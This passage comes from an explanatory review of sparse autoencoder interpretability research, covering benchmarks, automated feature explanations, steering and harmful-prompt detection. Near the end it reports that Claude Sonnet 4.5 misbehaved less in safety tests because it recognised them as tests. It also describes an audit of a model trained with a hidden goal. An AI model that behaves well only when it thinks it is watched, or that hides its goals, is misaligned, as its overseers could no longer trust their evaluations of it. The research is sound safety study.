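Smith then tried Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct algorithm and the meaning of every dimension are known in advance. But Tracr gives each variable its own dimension, which leaves no superposition for an SAE to undo. To try to create some, he used the original Tracr paper's method of learning a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions.

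The difficulty was compressing the model without changing what it computes. If the matrices for reading from and writing to the smaller stream can differ, the model in effect gains trainable layers and can learn a different algorithm. Even with a single shared matrix, the results were doubtful. One program that used 14 dimensions still had a fairly low loss when compressed to about half as many. But the compressed models made mistakes that the original program doesn't make, so they could not have been running it faithfully. Some of the possible compression was also uninteresting, because Tracr stores information that a given program doesn't need.

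Smith came to doubt that superposition would be natural in such a model. Suppose a language model has one circuit for task A and another for task B, and the tasks rarely occur in the same text. The circuits can share dimensions with little interference, because one is usually idle while the other runs. The variables within circuit A are in use at the same time, so overlapping them would cause interference whenever the model performed the task. A Tracr model performs one task on every input. If this argument is right, the sparsity that makes superposition useful comes from having many tasks, and a realistic test needs many features that seldom occur together. Smith offered the argument as a conceptual point and did not test it. The team gave up on compressed Tracr models and reported the work as a negative result.

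Later benchmarks generate activations directly, which lets them include many rarely active features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and most belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only if its more general parent does. No SAE fully recovered these features. The best design detected them with an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines the share of real occurrences caught with the share of detections that are correct. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974.

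*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a larger failure with simpler data, which consisted of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. Three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. In one version of the test, however, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them.

Smith's verdict therefore holds for the original toy network but not for synthetic data in general. Both benchmarks have more than 20 features per dimension, which fits his observation that crowding makes recovery harder. They can show that an SAE fails even when every feature is a direction, as the method assumes. A good score would be weaker evidence about language models, because nobody knows how many features those have or how strongly they are correlated. The generated data also involve no computation, so these benchmarks cannot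 be used to compare an SAE's features with the variables of a working algorithm, as Smith wanted to do with Tracr.

### Automated explanations with Gemini Ultra

For real language models, the best available check was to have people read the texts that activate a feature most, as the raters of the gated SAEs did. This is slow and subjective. Lieberum tried to automate it with Gemini Ultra, following a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. The model takes texts that strongly activate a feature and writes an explanation of what they have in common. It then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token of new text, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

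The prediction step is essential because language models will propose a pattern for any set of texts, even when the explanation is bad. Gemini seemed to explain features better when asked what pattern a set of words shared than when asked what a neuron fires on.

Gemini's predictions were noisy, since most were either 0 or 10. They were good for features that respond to a single token and poor for those that depend on words much earlier in the text. This could mislead researchers who compare SAE designs, because a design that learned more single-token features and fewer subtle ones would appear better. Lieberum had not seen this happen but considered it plausible.

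*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found another bias, towards overly broad explanations. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored highly. The researchers expected such errors to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

In the note's most striking example, Gemini explained a feature in a one-layer model that the researchers could not explain. Its explanation was that the feature fires after "why", or after a possessive followed by a noun, especially a noun for a group or organisation. According to a footnote, the researchers had tried for only 30 seconds, and Gemini got the numbers of its supporting examples wrong. The case shows that a model can suggest a pattern that people miss at a glance, which is useful for generating hypotheses, but it is weak evidence that Gemini interprets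 features better than people do. The team decided to keep scoring a random sample of features without drawing strong conclusions from the results.

### Weighting the scores by frequency

A year later, Google DeepMind found a problem with how researchers averaged these scores. The usual practice was to sample features uniformly, so a feature that fires on every tenth token counted as much as one that fires once in a million. In the team's 2025 post, Smith and colleagues recommended also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

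weighted score = Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

Here sᵢ is the explanation score of feature i and pᵢ is the share of tokens on which it fires. The weighted average describes the features active in a typical piece of text.

To show how the uniform average can fail, the progress update constructs an SAE that scores well on it despite relying on uninterpretable features. A small group of features does all the reconstruction in an uninterpretable way, while each remaining feature fires on one particular pair of tokens. Suppose the first group has 1,000 features, all active on every token, and the second has 99,000, each active on one token in 100,000. If features in the first group score 0 and those in the second score 1, the uniform average is 0.99. But a typical token activates 1,000 uninterpretable features and about one interpretable one, so the weighted average is about 0.001.

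The choice of average also mattered for real SAEs. The team compared gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, along with a JumpReLU variant that penalises features for firing too often. Uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but weighted averages showed that features generally became harder to explain as L0 rose, and that gated SAEs scored best at low L0. The variant's features instead became easier to explain at high L0, and the team could not identify why. However, weighted scores depend heavily on the text used, because a feature's frequency does. Frequent features may also be meaningful in ways that short explanations fail to capture.

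Weighting does not make the scores precise enough to distinguish similar SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested a standard version of automated interpretation in 2026. Scores varied little across repeated runs on the same SAE (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004), but they could not reliably distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained three times. Synthetic benchmarks cannot test the method, because their features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

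## Whether the features are useful for steering and detection

A feature can have a convincing explanation and still have no practical use. In the update, Google DeepMind acknowledged that mechanistic interpretability was not yet very useful for applications, unlike training on human feedback or tests for dangerous capabilities. The team also thought SAEs were unlikely to find safety-relevant features in models as small as the ones it was studying. Conmy and Nanda therefore tried activation steering, which works on small models and produces results that anyone can read. If steering with a feature succeeded, that would also suggest that the model uses the feature's direction in its computation, and that the SAE had found more than clusters in the data.

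### Steering towards anger and weddings

To make a steering vector, a researcher runs a model on two contrasting prompts and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. Adding the difference to the activations on a third prompt pushes the output towards whatever distinguished the first prompt from the second. Conmy and Nanda took their examples and their model, GPT-2 XL, from the blog post that introduced the technique.

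The researchers compared steering vectors on two measures. Success was the share of outputs containing words from a target vocabulary, such as words about weddings. Damage was the model's average loss on ordinary text while the vector was active. A larger multiple of a vector usually steers the model more strongly and does more damage, so they varied the multiple and plotted success against damage for each method.

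The original anger vector, which steers continuations of "I think you're", is GPT-2 XL's activations on "Anger" minus those on "Calm", taken just before layer 20. The model splits "Anger" into the tokens "An" and "ger". On "ger", one feature accounted for 16% of the summed activations, more than any other. Both the texts that activated it most and its effect on next-token probabilities indicated that it was a feature for anger. Adding this direction alone was a Pareto improvement on adding the full vector. The sample outputs were generated with the direction at just over 30 times its strength on the original token.

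Counting words is a crude way to measure anger. One of the four sample outputs calls the reader a fool but was counted as a failure because it contains no word from the list. Another was counted as a success because it contains "idiot", though it soon turns into a story about opening a package. The damage measure doesn't catch this drift because it uses other text. The experiment therefore shows that the feature produces angry words more often for the same damage, but not that it produces angrier text.

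The approach worked less well for the wedding steering vector, which is the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" minus those on "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The SAE split the first prompt into features that were mostly interpretable but very low-level, including one for the word "talk", one for "about", two for "weddings" and one for plurals. When Conmy and Nanda built a vector from only the interpretable features, it did worse than the original vector at every level of damage.

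They then passed both prompts through the SAE and subtracted one output from the other, keeping every feature. This vector was slightly better than the original at small and large multiples but notably worse at medium ones. The SAE had therefore kept much of the useful information that selecting features by hand had removed. Some of the missing information came from the negative prompt. The researchers started with the ten strongest features at each position of the positive prompt, and could improve this vector drastically by including three to five features that were active only on the negative prompt. The first three seemed to represent interpretable properties of the subtracted word "constantly". Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them helped, and suspected either an unexpected effect on the model or a fault in their metric.

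The SAE was more useful for cleaning up the original vector. Steering required both prompts to have the same length, so the shorter one was padded with spaces, and the vector contained two strong features for spaces. Removing the vector's components along those two directions improved its performance. This doesn't require the SAE to reconstruct the vector accurately, because the rest of the vector is unchanged.

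### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) investigated why SAE decompositions of steering vectors often work poorly. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They computed the vector by averaging the differences between activations over 340 pairs of prompts, then passed it directly through a Gemma Scope SAE. The strongest feature had an activation of 95.04. The same feature had an activation of 89.06 when they passed in a vector of zeros, so nearly all of its activation came from the encoder's offsets.

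The offsets dominate because a steering vector differs from the activations an SAE trains on. It is much shorter, and it lacks components that activations have on almost any text. For example, ordinary activations have a large negative component along the strongest feature's direction, and the encoder has learned a large positive offset to cancel it. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's removes the negative component, but the encoder still adds the offset, so the feature fires. Lengthening the vector does not restore the missing components.

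The other problem is that SAE activations cannot be negative. Of the features that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative prompts, so the steering vector should contain them with a minus sign. The SAE instead sets them to zero, and can also activate misleading features in their place. For example, one feature fired on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, and its direction was nearly opposite (cosine similarity −0.82) to that of a second feature that rarely fired on either. Subtracting the first feature is therefore similar to adding the second, so the decomposition includes the second feature even though it has little to do with the prompts.

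The need for negative coefficients fits the wedding result, because features from the subtracted prompt mattered there. Offsets were not a problem in that experiment, since Conmy and Nanda encoded the two prompts separately and each was an ordinary input. Mayne and colleagues proposed the same procedure to avoid both problems, though the update had already shown that it only partly works. They noted that one likely reason is that it introduces the SAE's reconstruction error twice. Using ITO to decompose a steering vector also avoids the offsets, but it still needs some way to handle negative coefficients.

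### Comparisons with prompting and other baselines

Conmy and Nanda compared their features only with existing steering vectors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods a developer might try, including telling the model what to write about. A language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on fluency, on whether it follows the user's instruction and on whether it includes the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. For example, an output full of wedding vocabulary scores zero if it ignores the instruction.

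Prompting scored 0.894 on average and SAEs 0.165. A difference-in-means vector also scored higher than SAEs, at 0.239. This vector is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that do not. Wu and colleagues attribute the low SAE score partly to poor labels. If a feature's automated explanation is wrong, steering with it will produce the wrong concept even if the feature itself works well.

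To follow up on the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, which users had tagged by topic, to find SAE features that fired on posts with a given tag and seldom on others. They kept the 50 best matches, after filtering out rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several forums, these features scored about as well as *AxBench* reports for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better. A set of 100 random features with their existing labels scored about as low as the SAE features in *AxBench*.

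This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that bad labels had made them hard to find, but it does not overturn the benchmark's ranking. *AxBench* tests 500 concepts fixed in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts for which their search had found a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too, but they reused its *AxBench* score instead of rerunning it. Their method also needs labelled text, which is enough to build a difference-in-means vector without training an SAE. They describe steering as "controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm what a feature represents.

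Other results are also better than the *AxBench* scores but weaker than the update's optimism would suggest. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, found that one feature associated with reasoning beat difference-in-means vectors on mathematics benchmarks and matched them on a test of instruction following. Steering at constant strength often made the model repeat a single word, so Xie reduced the strength from token to token. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* tried to make a Llama model obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. Its refined method did better than *AxBench* would suggest, but a plain instruction in the system prompt worked better, and steering with several Eiffel Tower features was little better than steering with one.

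### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's own main test was of detection. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported trying to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. Probes learn from labels and SAEs do not, so the team expected probes to do better on data like their training data. It expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

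The researchers used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples and 3,850 examples in the unfamiliar set. The unfamiliar set came from different datasets and included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that were absent from the training set. It also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as requests only to repeat a text in capital letters.

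The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar set. A classifier based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One based on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did.

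The team suspected that its SAEs did worse because they had not been trained on the model's own chat responses. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap. Classifiers with five or more features came closer, but a small gap generally remained. Part of the loss came from the SAEs themselves. On unfamiliar data, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, which could use every feature at once, scored 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones. On familiar test data, the difference was under 0.003.

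Smith and colleagues could not say which explanation for the result was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also have represented accidental patterns as cleanly as the real ones, so that a sparse classifier would be no more likely to use the real ones. The team thought several of these were probably true, and became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The result is therefore stronger evidence against SAEs as a practical tool than against the idea that they find real features.

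The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the datasets. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting the punctuation. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe that performed best had also benefited from the SAE. They suspected they could have found the flaws without it, since Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had found similar ones by looking at the texts that most activate a linear probe.

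Kantamneni and colleagues had compared the two methods on a much wider range of datasets. SAE-based classifiers rarely won, and only when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little training data. These classifiers did better on simple concepts for which the SAE had one highly relevant feature. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single feature was about as accurate as the dataset's labels, which contained many errors. Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse when the classifier used each feature's highest activation in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that this approach does not systematically beat a probe with an attention mechanism, which can also use the whole prompt.

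### The decision to do less SAE research

In the same post, Smith and colleagues announced that the team would make fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The probing result alone would not have led to this decision, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results in steering and in unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model, and the clear successes mostly involved narrow tasks with simple concepts. The team argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. It thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, though it still expected them to be useful in some situations, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour.

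On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, describing "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when the team judged progress by the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. New designs improved this trade-off, but nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. The team now recommends trying the simplest methods first and testing methods on "proxy tasks", which have measurable outcomes and stand in for a problem expected in future AI systems.

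Its main example shows the opposite of the anger result. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Google DeepMind admitted that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

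The retrospective still calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, or finding things nobody knew to look for. Researchers studying why models make things up came across features that fire on names the model has learned facts about, and others that fire on names it hasn't. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer instead of declining to give one, or refuse a question it could have answered. Researchers would have had to suspect that the model represented this distinction before they could build a labelled dataset for it.

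SAEs also helped in an auditing exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers had to find it. Google DeepMind praised the exercise but noted in a footnote that the auditors had access to data containing a few obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful methods were essentially a sophisticated search for those documents, and Google DeepMind doubted that they would work on a model with a real hidden goal.

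The team also continued to release SAEs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced SAEs for every layer of every model in the Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. The team applied what it had learned by then, training JumpReLU SAEs with a Matryoshka loss and a penalty on features that fire too often. Each SAE trained on a base model also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. Another organisation, Decode Research, released Matryoshka SAEs for the newer Gemma 4 models in May 2026, according to Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing features.

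### Objections to the pragmatic turn

A commenter on the retrospective objected that asking how each project will be useful steers researchers away from important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Google DeepMind had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right, but argued that most interpretability researchers already prefer work driven by curiosity, so the field would benefit if some of them focused more on usefulness.

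In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compared pragmatic methods to changing software settings until a program happens to work, with no way to tell when it will fail again. Future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and an alignment method is more likely to keep working on them if researchers know why it works. Gao also rejected the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers could, for example, replace a model's activations with ones predicted from human explanations and measure how much performance survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, leaving much room for measurable progress.

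Gao's argument supports the ambition behind SAEs more than SAEs themselves. The post's main evidence of progress comes from new models that OpenAI trained to have few connections, in which half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour. A commenter replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail to hold in mind.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, questioned in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* whether networks need a learned dictionary. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer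 are easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that this extends to language models. If it holds, researchers could study neurons directly, and the main reason for training SAEs would disappear.
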